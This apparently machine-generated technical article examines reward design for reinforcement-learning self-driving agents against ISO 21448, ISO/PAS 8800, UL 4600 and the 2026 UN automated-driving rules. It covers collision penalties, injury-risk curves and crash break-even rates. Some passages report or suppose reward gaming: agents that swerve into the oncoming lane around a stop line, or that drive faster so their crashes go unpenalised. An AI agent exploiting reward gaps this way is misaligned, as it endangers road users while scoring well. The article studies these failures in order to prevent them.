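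An agent is indifferent to any outcome that its reward omits, a problem that Knox and colleagues include in their checks for reward functions. If the reward has no term for blocking an ambulance, an agent that blocks one in a traffic jam receives no penalty, however often the simulator includes ambulances.

### A faulty reward as an insufficiency of specification

The missing ambulance term looks like what ISO 21448 calls an *insufficiency of specification*. ISO defines this as a "specification, possibly incomplete" that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it.

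The Tartu agents that drove around the red stop line fit this definition well. The incomplete specification was the penalty on a line that covered only one lane, the triggering condition was a red light with room to go around the line, and the hazardous behaviour was driving into the oncoming lane.

The definition doesn't mention reward functions, so this is an interpretation, but it has some support. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward functions of individual components as an example of insufficient specification under ISO 21448. It demonstrates the problem with two agents on a simple grid. Each agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a target, and neither its reward nor its observations include the other agent. In one layout, the two have to pass through the same bottleneck to reach targets on opposite sides. Rewards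 that make sense for each agent alone led to worse performance and to failures that could be dangerous in a real system. The grid is too simple to show much about how often this happens on roads, but the gap between what the designers wanted and what they rewarded is the same.

A reward function seems to count as part of the specification under ISO's definition, though some engineers would object that it is only a training tool. They would say that the vehicle's specification is a separate document, which presumably tells the car to stay out of the oncoming lane, so the Tartu specification was fine and the policy failed to meet it. ISO's notes mostly answer this objection by extending the term to requirements that engineers derive from the specification, even if a company does not call those requirements a specification. A reward function seems to fit this description because it translates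 the vehicle's requirements into a form that a training algorithm can use. The standard's scope also covers specifications for individual electronic elements as well as for the whole vehicle. ISO kept this wording for the second edition, which reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

The objection identifies a real distinction, because a good reward can still produce a bad policy. Comparing the returns for a dangerous drive and a safe drive through the same scenario can help tell the cases apart. If the dangerous drive scores higher, the reward is at fault, and further training will only make the agent better at driving dangerously. If the safe drive scores higher, the agent has not learned the higher-scoring behavior, which is closer to a *performance insufficiency*. In Tartu, swinging around the line probably scored higher than waiting behind it, which would mean the reward was at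 fault.

If this interpretation is right, a company that follows ISO 21448 has to look for gaps in its reward function, estimate the risk they create and fix them if the risk is too high. This is useful, but the standard defines an insufficient specification by the hazardous behaviour it contributes to, so a designer can't use that definition to tell whether a reward is sufficient before training an agent on it.

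### A SOTIF analysis of a planner

The nearest thing to a worked example comes from a planner that does not learn at all. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, examined a generic motorway planner that uses *model predictive control*. Every 50 milliseconds, the planner predicts the next six seconds of driving and searches for the path with the lowest cost. In slightly simplified notation, it minimises

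$$\ell_s + \sum_{t=1}^{120} \left(\ell_e + \ell_o + \ell_u\right)$$

The term $\ell_s$ rewards progress along the road, $\ell_e$ penalises distance from the lane centre, $\ell_o$ penalises closeness to obstacles, and $\ell_u$ penalises heavy or jerky use of the controls. Engineers tune the weight of each term. A driving reward has much the same terms, but the planner also has a hard constraint against collisions, so it must reject any path that it predicts will hit something, however much progress the path would bring.

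Conrad and Schildbach applied several of the analysis methods that ISO suggests, one at a time. They examined the operational design domain, the system architecture, the planner's algorithm, its dependence on other modules, and extreme values such as maximum side wind on a steeply banked road. They also collected triggering conditions from earlier publications and brainstormed others from the warning signs used on German motorways. They listed 40 numbered triggering conditions, many with variants, and 14 insufficiencies. They knew of no triggering condition for one insufficiency, in which the solver finds no path for purely numerical reasons.

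| Triggering condition | Insufficiency | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle follows too closely behind | The planner ignores traffic behind it in its lane | Penalise hard braking and include the gap behind in the tuning |
| A stationary queue lies just beyond the six-second horizon | The car cannot stop within the horizon | Lower the maximum speed |
| Traffic is congested | The planner cannot help form a corridor for ambulances | Add a special driving mode |
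| Right of way is unclear where lanes merge | The car is too cautious or gets stuck | Model how other drivers respond |
| An object falls from a truck | The planner may find no safe path in time | Switch to a backup planner with different weights and no comfort limits |

The tailgating vehicle is the clearest case of a SOTIF analysis leading to a change in an objective. The planner's collision constraint deliberately excluded vehicles behind the car in the same lane, because those vehicles are responsible for keeping a safe distance. The analysis identified this exclusion as a gap, and the remedy was to add a penalty and change the weights.

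Copying that remedy into a reward function could be dangerous. In the planner, the hard constraint still prevents the car from hitting something in front to avoid a braking penalty. An agent whose reward consists only of weighted terms has no such constraint, and might brake too gently for a pedestrian. Abouelazm and colleagues found hard-braking penalties in two of the driving rewards they reviewed and warned that these could conflict with safety.

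Other remedies leave the objective alone and restrict where the car may drive. Conrad and Schildbach limit the speed so that the car can always stop within the planning horizon:

$$v_{\max} = 6\ \text{s} \times a$$

where a is the braking available in the worst conditions. The original domain included roads with a friction coefficient as low as 0.15, on which a car can brake at only about 1.5 m/s². The limit there would be about 32 km/h, which is hardly practical on a motorway. They also propose raising the minimum friction and the minimum temperature, the latter from −20°C to +4°C. A designer can restrict a learned policy in the same way without touching its reward.

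Conrad and Schildbach did their analysis on paper and leave a full simulation study to future work, so nobody yet knows how many of the 40 conditions would cause trouble or how much the remedies would help. The analysis was good at finding terms missing from the objective, but it did not determine how much those terms should count. They call for "proper tuning" without giving the weights, and they set no acceptable accident rate.

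### Training scenarios and release criteria

A list of triggering conditions may be more useful to a reward designer as a set of training scenarios than as a source of penalties. In the parked-car example, Nolte and colleagues derive a requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas, in line with ISO/PAS 8800, a later specification on AI in road vehicles. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is to place pedestrians behind parked cars in the simulator. The existing collision penalty then gives the agent a reason to slow down, without a new reward term. Wrong-way drivers, fallen cargo and sudden ice, all from Conrad and Schildbach's list, could be added to the simulator in the same way.

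Software can extend such a list. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that generates unusual scenarios and runs them in a 3D simulator. A scenario counts as a triggering condition if the vehicle violates a safety constraint at any moment during the run. Engineers still have to write the constraint, and the method finds new scenarios that violate it.

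Triggering conditions also go out of date, because each one exposes a particular insufficiency in a particular policy. After retraining, the agent may handle every scenario on the old list but have new weaknesses elsewhere. Engineers need to repeat the search for triggering conditions after each substantial round of training. They also need to keep some scenarios out of training to test whether the agent can handle hidden pedestrians in general or only those it has already encountered.

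Acceptance criteria and validation targets are most useful when a company decides whether to release a trained policy. If engineers set them before training, nobody can treat a high return as proof that a policy is safe when its accident rate is above the limit. If the policy fails, engineers can change the reward, the training scenarios or the operational design domain and try again. Turning an accident rate into practical tests is still difficult. Nolte and colleagues say that breaking down whole-vehicle measures into pass-fail criteria remains a challenge, whether or not the vehicle uses machine learning.

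ISO added a clause on operation to the 2022 edition, so the work continues after release. If cars on the road run into a hazardous scenario that nobody had simulated, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, and engineers can add it to training. The retrained policy may then behave differently in scenarios that the old one had already passed, so the company has to retest those before sending out the update.

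## What later standards and regulations add

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 do not give a reward designer a safety objective that a computer can measure, a tolerated level of risk, or a rule for trading safety against progress. Newer documents deal more specifically with AI and automated driving. They include the first global rules for automated driving systems (ADS), which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026. Several of these documents supply part of what the two ISO standards lack.

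| Document | Measurable objective | Tolerated risk | Safety against progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | Yes, for single AI components | Comes from the ISO 21448 analysis | No rule |
| ISO/TS 5083, on designing and testing an ADS | Developer chooses | Developer chooses | No rule |
| UL 4600, on safety cases for autonomous vehicles | Indicators that the developer chooses | Developer defines it in the safety case | No rule |
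| IEEE 2846, on assumptions about road users | Variables without values | None | Indirect, through what the car need not expect |
| UN rules of June 2026 | Required behaviours, mostly in words | Level of a "competent and careful" human driver | No unreasonable disruption of traffic |

### Requirements for AI components

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and SOTIF to components that contain an AI model. Engineers derive *AI safety requirements* for each component from the vehicle's safety requirements, then add to them based on safety analyses, known weaknesses and desired properties such as robustness.

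In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) work through an example for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The danger is that a car on a similar road beside the motorway misjudges its location and offers the feature anyway. This hazard is only QM (quality management) under ISO 26262, but because it is rated S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, ISO 21448 still requires engineers to assess the remaining risk. The first requirement is to use several kinds of sensor to confirm that the car is inside its operational design domain (ODD). From this they derive nine requirements for the perception software, most of them numerical. The software must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. If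 its confidence that the car is inside the ODD drops below 0.80, it must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds.

Engineers could test each of these, but the numbers don't follow from a tolerated level of risk. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest comparing test results with a SOTIF target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and tightening the requirements if the system misses it. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 km. The system would meet the target only if at most one in a thousand of these led to an undesired event, and the example gives no reason to expect that. The 99% also seems to conflict with the limit of one error in ten hours. The software computes its confidence at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each counted as a classification, a 1% error rate would allow 1,800 errors. Abbaspour and colleagues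 call the example a proof of concept, so the method matters more than the values.

A driving policy is harder to specify this way, because no label gives the right action. According to the same summary of ISO/PAS 8800, the data requirements apply to supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning, but reinforcement learning is not listed. In reinforcement learning, the simulator's scenarios largely take the place of a dataset, and the reward largely takes the place of labels. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for engineers to link each AI safety requirement to requirements on the data, in both directions. A reward designer could probably do something similar by listing, for each safety requirement, the scenarios that test it and the reward terms that express it. This would make it easy to spot a requirement with no reward term before training.

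### Safety cases and acceptable risk

ISO/TS 5083, which ISO published in 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating a whole ADS at automation Levels 3 and 4. The developer still has to justify an acceptable level of risk. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles that developers can use for this under ISO 21448:

- GAMAB: the new system is at least as good overall as the one it replaces.
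- Positive risk balance: the safety benefits outweigh any new risks.
- ALARP: the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
- MEM: the risk is small compared with the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

Of these criteria, only ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") explicitly weighs safety against other things. It lets developers stop reducing a risk when the cost of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. A reward function makes a similar trade-off at every step, but ALARP doesn't specify how to weigh crashes against minutes saved.

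UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, has the developer define "acceptable" in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the standard's definitions with those of the ISO standards. According to the paper, car makers usually check in practice that no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk, and ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to calculate the total risk. UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risk of the whole vehicle. It also counts damage to property and the environment and injuries to animals as losses, so it covers dented cars, which ISO 21448 leaves out. Both features bring it closer to a reinforcement learning return, which adds up every penalty in the reward formula, whatever caused it.

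UL 4600 also requires *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements that developers keep checking after release to see whether the claims in the safety case still hold. A good indicator would reveal a problem before it causes crashes. The European Commission tested some candidates on SHRP2, a collection of recordings of American drivers with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises documents from UN meetings on vehicle rules. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

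That is good evidence that the measures carry information about danger, but a developer cannot determine from a ranking how small a gap is too small. An indicator that works on human drivers may also work less well as a reward, because an agent trained on it can learn to keep its distance from the car ahead while taking risks the indicator does not measure.

### Assumptions about other road users

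IEEE 2846, published in 2022, covers a narrower problem. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a model of safe driving should include, such as how hard the car ahead may brake and how long another driver takes to respond, but it doesn't set their values. A model needs these assumptions because whether a gap is safe depends on what other people might do next.

The assumed values greatly affect how much room a car must leave. A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) stops in 25 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s², and in 50 metres at 4 m/s². The car behind may therefore need 25 metres more room if its designers assume that the car in front will brake at the higher rate. Assuming the worst of every road user isn't practical, because a car designed to allow for every oncoming vehicle swerving into its lane could hardly drive on a two-way road. Whoever picks the values also decides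 which dangers the car may disregard so that it can keep moving, although IEEE 2846 does not present this as a trade between safety and progress.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) converts such assumptions into safe distances. A designer who uses these distances in a reward should check that the simulated traffic stays within the assumptions. If simulated drivers brake harder than the assumed maximum, the agent can keep the RSS distance and still be penalized for a crash.

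### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN forum adopted two parallel texts. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can choose to put into national law. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) binds the countries that apply it and is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying treaty on 30 July, and R185 takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It therefore cannot be in force before the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that the rules would enter into force in about a month.

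Manufacturers must run a *safety management system*, a set of company-wide processes for finding and handling safety problems over a vehicle's whole life, and have it audited. They also need a safety case with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. After release, they must report critical events promptly and safety data every year (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In March, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on these processes than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

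Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes several behavioural requirements from the January draft of the GTR, including "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". When a collision is unavoidable, the ADS must aim to make it less severe. It must also obey traffic law and avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic.

The requirement on severity is easy to translate into a reward, and it rules out some existing designs. With a flat collision penalty like the one in *AXE*, an agent that can no longer avoid a crash loses the same amount at 50 km/h as at 10 km/h, so the penalty gives it no reason to brake. The Tartu penalty grows with speed, so the agent loses less if it brakes before impact.

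"Shall not cause" is more difficult, because a simulator detects a collision but not what caused it. SAE, the engineering society that defined the levels of driving automation, proposed guidance on this in spring 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer would analyse the root cause of any collision during its own road testing or the authority's tests. If the ADS played a part, the manufacturer would have to show that it had dealt with the cause before approval. Engineers can investigate a handful of test crashes, but a simulator would need an automatic rule to determine the causes of the thousands that occur in training.

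The ban on unreasonable disruption is the closest thing in the UN rules to a reward term for progress, since a car that never moves off at a junction would presumably break it. Under British guidance on the clause, the car may still join a motorway, slow for a traffic light or wait to turn, even though other drivers have to adjust. Neither the clause nor the guidance specifies how many seconds of delay are unreasonable, or how much risk the car may take to avoid them.

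Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the January draft. The annexes contain some figures, such as a deceleration value of 4 m/s² that an amendment confirmed in May, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), but this value does not limit how often a car may crash. The European Union's approval rules come closer to such a limit. The original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, and lets manufacturers justify a different one.

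At an average of 50 km/h, that is one death per 500 million km. The limit gives a designer the X that ISO 21448 left open, but a training algorithm could hardly learn from it directly. One of the Tartu models used 630 years of simulated driving, or about 5.5 million hours. A policy at the European limit would be expected to cause about half a death in that time, so even a run that long would not be enough to reliably distinguish a policy that meets the limit from one that is twice as dangerous.

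### No learning after release

Sandhu and colleagues describe the UN framework in a heading as prohibiting AI that modifies itself, but they explain only that it assumes the software will not change its driving by learning in the vehicle in real time. The difference may not matter much in practice, because a manufacturer whose cars kept learning would have to defend a safety case with test results from a policy that the cars no longer used.

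The reward function therefore acts only before release. The company freezes the network's weights after training, and the car receives no reward on the road. It doesn't become more likely to drive around the stop line at a red light after doing so without consequence, and it doesn't learn from hitting a cyclist. Any flaw in the policy caused by a gap in the reward remains until the company retrains the policy and releases an update.

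Abbaspour and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 requires engineers to re-approve any modified AI system before it goes back into operation. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a lighter approach for the UN rules, under which regulators would oversee a company's AI processes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid re-approving each model update. It would speed up corrections to a faulty reward, but also the release of any new faults.

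Some systems adapt on the road without learning in this sense. The motorway planner that Conrad and Schildbach analysed minimises a cost function every 50 milliseconds, but the function's formula never changes. A neural network with a memory might drive more gently after the wheels slip, even though its trained values stay fixed. The UN drafting group has listed "software parameter adaptation" and end-to-end AI systems for a second phase of work, so the boundary between adaptation and learning may become clearer. The group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

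### Turning "competent and careful" into a driver model

Under the UN rules, an ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This differs from matching the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. Guidance that the drafting group discussed in July 2026 treats the "competent and careful" standard as a general concept. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply it, either by comparing the ADS with a reference driver or by examining its behaviour. Neither approach has priority. The forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027.

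Computing a reference driver requires assumptions about what the driver notices, how quickly they react and how hard they brake. An older rule, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, gives example values for a scenario in which a slower car cuts in from the next lane. The model driver notices the car once it has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

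If the other car keeps a constant speed, these values give the smallest gap at which the model driver avoids a crash:

$$d = u\left(t_r + \frac{t_b}{2}\right) + \frac{u^2}{2a} - \frac{a\,t_b^2}{24}$$

Here u is the difference in speed between the two cars, $t_r$ is the total reaction time of 1.15 seconds, $t_b$ is the 0.6 seconds braking takes to build up, and a is the deceleration at full braking. With a speed difference of 10 m/s, the gap needed to avoid a crash is about 21 metres. An ADS that crashes after a cut-in at 30 metres has done worse than the model driver, but at 15 metres the model driver would have crashed too. The result depends heavily on the parameters, and half a second more reaction time would raise the required gap to 26 metres.

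Using the model to decide which crashes to penalise would be a mistake. If the agent is excused whenever the model driver would also have crashed from the same speed and gap, it can avoid the penalty by driving faster, which also earns it more reward for progress. Suppose the agent is passing a slow queue and a car pulls out 40 metres ahead. If the agent is 10 m/s faster than the queue, the model driver needs 21 metres to avoid a crash, so the agent is penalised for crashing. If it is 20 m/s faster, the model driver needs about 55 metres, so the crash is excused.

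The underlying problem is that this model covers competence but very little of being careful. It reacts well once a car cuts in, but it has no rule for slowing down beside a queue in the first place. A fairer comparison would give the reference driver the whole drive, including the choice of speed. Using the accident rate λ from the discussion of SOTIF, the condition for a policy π in traffic D would be

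$$\lambda(\pi, D) \le \lambda(\pi_{\text{ref}}, D)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference driver. This has a real advantage over a fixed limit of one accident per X km, because more fog in the simulator affects both sides. But it needs a reference driver that can handle junctions, hidden pedestrians and unclear right of way, which is most of the work of building an automated driver. The designer would also have to show that people regard the result as competent and careful.

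### Koopman and Widen's broader definition

Koopman and Widen think that the standards define safety too narrowly. Koopman was the main author of the original UL 4600, so he is not a neutral judge of the alternatives, but their argument rests mainly on incidents on public roads. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. In such cases, a car had often stopped as a precaution because it could not handle a situation, and it was in the way even though it had not crashed. Although none of the reports definitively showed that anyone had been hurt, delaying a fire engine is plainly a safety problem.

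In another incident, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but still hit her. It stopped, lost track of her, and then pulled over with her underneath. This case is a particular concern for reward designers because in *AXE*, and for the more careful agents in Tartu, a collision ends the run, so the agent gets no training in what to do after hitting someone.

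Koopman and Widen identify four tasks that human drivers used to handle and that existing definitions of safety neglect: coping with unforeseen situations, recognising when conditions exceed the car's limits, fitting in with other road users, and respecting law and ethics. They propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of *safety constraints*. These would usually include a limit on total risk, and could also cover traffic law, blocked emergency vehicles or harm that falls unfairly on one group. Their definition of risk also includes patterns of losses, which may matter more than the same losses would separately.

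Like Warg and colleagues, they warn that a good overall safety figure can hide who gets hurt. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated cars halve road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. A reward with the same penalty for every death would score this as a large improvement, while a separate limit on pedestrian deaths could rule it out.

Constraints like this work well in a simulator, which can count pedestrian deaths and blocked fire engines separately. Patterns across a fleet are harder to catch. Eleven of the 74 San Francisco incidents took place around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. Much of this concentration may be because the area is one of the busiest for emergency calls. Either way, no single drive contains the pattern, so a reward computed step by step cannot detect it. The company would have to look for it in fleet data and then change the training or restrict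 where the cars operate.

Koopman and Widen expect companies that mainly want to comply with a standard to choose whichever reading costs least. This seems a realistic answer to the objection that engineers could interpret the existing terms more broadly. A more serious objection is that their definition has no clear boundary. For example, they count passengers lost from public transport as a safety concern because buses and trains are safer than cars. They also leave open which stakeholders set constraints and what to do when two constraints conflict. They present the definitions as the start of a discussion, and a designer who adopted them would still have to choose every limit.

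The UN rules still define safety in terms of "unreasonable risk", but they address some of the same incidents by adding specific duties, such as not disrupting traffic unreasonably. Under the draft guidance, an ADS also needs a strategy for responding when police or other road-safety officials tell it to pull over, give way or move. These duties are easier to simulate than a general concern for stakeholders, and they would cover many of the cases of blocked fire engines. They would not prevent the outcome in which fewer people die overall but more of them are pedestrians.

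## Choosing the penalty for a collision

The two ISO standards and the newer rules don't specify a penalty for a collision, so the designer has to choose one. The penalty should be higher for worse collisions. It also has to be large compared with the reward for progress toward the destination, or the agent will risk a crash to save a few seconds.

### What counts as a collision

A simulator usually registers a collision when the rectangular boxes around two objects overlap. *Apollo World*, for example, deducts 10 points when the boxes around two road users overlap. The boxes don't always match the objects. In CARLA, the box around a light pole can extend over the lane. Sisask and colleagues left such objects out of what their agents observe, so the agents occasionally hit them.

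An overlap between the car and another object doesn't show who was at fault. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Gigaflow, reviews all 187 collisions that its policy had in 44,097 short scenarios based on real traffic. Simulated drivers caused 55.6% of them, for example by swerving into the car. Another 41.7% began with the car already touching something, usually a pedestrian. The other five were avoidable and the policy's fault.

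If the agent weren't penalised for crashes that others cause, it would lose its incentive to drive defensively. Penalising every collision preserves that incentive and does little harm while penalties are small. If no driver could have avoided a crash, the penalty lowers the score of every policy that drives by the same amount, so it doesn't change which of them scores best. Gigaflow's developers penalised every collision and also made the traffic less predictable, by having up to 5% of the simulated drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments.

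A collision count also doesn't show how hard the impacts were. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares the driving model DrivoR with a version trained through self-play. DrivoR did better on the "Extreme" tier of the test, but its collisions averaged 5.27 m/s, against 1.95 m/s for the self-play version. The paper attributes DrivoR's advantage to a less safe driving style.

### The penalties in use

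The simplest penalty is a fixed number of points for any collision. Abouelazm and colleagues object that this penalizes a slow scrape as heavily as a fast crash into a pedestrian.

Some designers vary the penalty by what the car hits. CIRL, a 2018 system for driving in CARLA, deducts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for anything else, such as a tree. The penalty is still the same for denting another car's bumper as for killing a pedestrian. A finer scale would also require the agent to tell road users apart. The perception software on the Tartu team's real car doesn't distinguish pedestrians from vehicles, so the policy would have to estimate which is which from size and speed.

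Other reward functions base the penalty on damage to the car. According to Knox and colleagues, the original CARLA reward from 2017 gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 times the damage, which was scored from 0 to 1. The penalty for wrecking the car was therefore equal to the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress.

Speed is easier to measure than damage. LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, uses

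$$r_{\text{crash}} = -x\,(v^2 + 0.5)$$

where v is the car's speed in metres per second and x is 1,000. The squared term grows in proportion to the car's kinetic energy, and the 0.5 keeps some penalty for contact at a standstill. Gigaflow and the Tartu agents use penalties that grow in a straight line. Gigaflow's most cautious setting deducts 3 + 0.1v points.

The penalties from these formulas rise at very different rates between 5 m/s (18 km/h) and 15 m/s (54 km/h). The last three rows of the table give the risk to a pedestrian at the same speeds.

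| Penalty or risk | At 5 m/s | At 15 m/s | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 10 | 10 | None |
| Gigaflow, most cautious setting | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| Tartu agents, with C at 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 times |
| LeTS-Drive | 25,500 | 225,500 | 8.8 times |
| Chance of at least moderate injury | 20% | 83% | 4 times |
| Chance of at least serious injury | 6% | 64% | 10 times |
| Chance of death | 0.2% | 13% | 73 times |

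### Comparing penalties with injuries

The risks come from formulas that Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted to 202 American crashes. Both work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and the study appeared in a journal in 2025. Their *injury-risk curves* give the probability of an injury at each impact speed. For an average pedestrian and an average vehicle, the curve for serious injury or death is

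$$P_{\text{serious}}(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,0.460 - 0.091\,(u - 42.79)}}$$

where u is the impact speed in km/h and 42.79 is the average speed in the sample. "Serious" means at least 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, the medical scale that ISO 26262 also uses.

Between 5 and 15 m/s, the squared penalty follows the risk of serious injury well. The straight-line penalties rise much too slowly with speed, so an agent that can no longer stop in time gains little by braking. At higher speeds, the squared penalty rises too fast. It nearly triples between 15 and 25 m/s, while the risk of serious injury is already 64% at 15 m/s and so can't even double.

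The fit also depends on which injury the designer cares about. Suppose a death counts as 1 and a serious injury that isn't fatal counts as h. The penalty could then be proportional to the expected harm:

$$c(v) = P_{\text{death}}(v) + h\,\big[P_{\text{serious}}(v) - P_{\text{death}}(v)\big]$$

This penalty is 23 times as high at 15 m/s as at 5 m/s when h is 0.1, and 12 times as high when h is 0.5. The curves give the probabilities, but somebody still has to decide how many serious injuries are as bad as a death. The severity classes in ISO 26262 don't specify this either.

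A designer should also check whose injuries the curves describe. Monfort and Mueller excluded pedestrians under 16 and included only people struck by the front of a vehicle. The vehicle's shape also matters. As impact speed rises from 24 to 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury rises from 9% to 52% for a car of median height and from 11% to 91% for a median pickup. A European designer would probably want a lower curve, because American risks are similar to German ones for ordinary cars but higher for the whole American fleet.

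None of this covers crashes between cars, where the agent's own speed can be a poor measure of severity. If a car travelling at 15 m/s touches the back of one travelling at 14 m/s, the collision is gentle, but the Tartu penalty is the same as for hitting a parked truck at 15 m/s. A car waiting at a red light has a speed of zero but can still be hit violently from behind. The difference in velocity between the two vehicles would be a better input to the penalty, and a simulator can easily provide it.

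### How many trips a crash is worth

Even correct ratios don't determine how large the penalties should be overall. If a designer multiplies every penalty by ten, the ratio between the penalties for a fast crash and a slow one stays the same, but the agent has a much stronger incentive to avoid both.

Knox and colleagues propose a way to check the size. They compare three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. Staying parked is certain, while setting off is a gamble between success and a crash. At some probability of success p, the gamble is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

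$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

This is the *indifference point*. A policy that crashes more often than this scores worse than one that never leaves the kerb.

Take a 10 km trip that is worth 1 point if it succeeds and 0 if the car stays parked. A drive that crashes halfway is worth −K points in total, including whatever the agent earned before the crash. The equation becomes

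$$0 = p - (1-p)K \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{p}{1-p} = K$$

so the reward breaks even at K successful trips for every crash. Each successful trip covers 10 km, and the drive that ends in a crash adds 5 km, which gives

$$\text{km per collision} = 10K + 5 = 10\,(K + 0.5)$$

With K at 100, the penalty for a collision equals the reward for a hundred successful trips, and driving breaks even at one collision per 1,005 km. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year at that rate would crash about fifteen times a year. Raising the break-even point to one collision per 500,000 km requires a K of about 50,000.

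Human crash rates give a rough idea of how safe a driving agent should be. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites about one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco, where driving is harder. These rates correspond to a K of about 80,000 and 2,500. The gap probably also reflects differences in which minor crashes each study counts, so the designer has to decide what counts as a collision before choosing K.

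### What earlier rewards tolerated

Knox and colleagues applied the method to reward functions published between 2017 and 2020. They studied ten in detail and could calculate the three returns for nine. Seven of the nine gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked. Under the original CARLA reward, for example, an agent that crashed halfway along a 1 km route earned 500 points for progress and lost about 2 for leaving its lane, while a parked car scored zero.

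The other two ranked the drives correctly but still tolerated a lot of crashes. One, for crossing intersections, broke even at 0.11 km per collision. The other was LeTS-Drive, with its factor of 1,000. Its routes are about 40 metres long and its cars average 1.35 m/s, so a crash costs about 2,300 points. A successful drive returns −31 points, and a parked car loses 120 because it pays for every moment until the time limit. The return for a drive that crashes is about −2,342 (the paper prints −515.71, which doesn't match its own result), and the break-even point is

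$$\left(\frac{-120 + 2342}{-31 + 120} + 0.5\right) \times 0.04\ \text{km} \approx 1.02\ \text{km per collision}$$

The penalty outweighs the benefit of 25 successful drives, but 25 drives of 40 metres only add up to a kilometre.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash by multiplying the crash rate for that age group by 37. Under all nine rewards, a policy that crashed that often would score higher by driving than by staying parked. Under the strictest reward, LeTS-Drive's, this would be true even of a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often.

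The estimates use rough assumptions, including a 1 km route wherever a paper gave no length, and one of the seven rewards that ranked the crash higher was for a racing video game. The results are still so far from human driving that better assumptions would make little difference. The survey is several years old and covers research prototypes.

### The same calculation for a 2026 reward

The Tartu reward is recent and its weights are public, so it makes a good test. The calculation needs several assumptions:

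- The collision coefficient C is 1, as in the team's tests.
- The agent drives at a constant 10 m/s, which is also the speed limit, and crashes at that speed.
- Waypoints are exactly 5 seconds apart, which is their average spacing at the speed limit.
- A successful trip has eight waypoints, so it lasts 40 seconds and covers 400 metres.
- A parked car earns nothing.
- The agent breaks no other rules, and the small rewards for moving and for staying in lane don't count.
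- Later rewards count in full.

A successful trip earns 8 × 0.25 = 2 points. A drive that crashes halfway earns 1 point from four waypoints and loses 1 × (1 + 0.1 × 10) = 2 points, for a total of −1. The break-even point is then

$$\left(\frac{0 - (-1)}{2 - 0} + 0.5\right) \times 0.4\ \text{km} = 0.4\ \text{km per collision}$$

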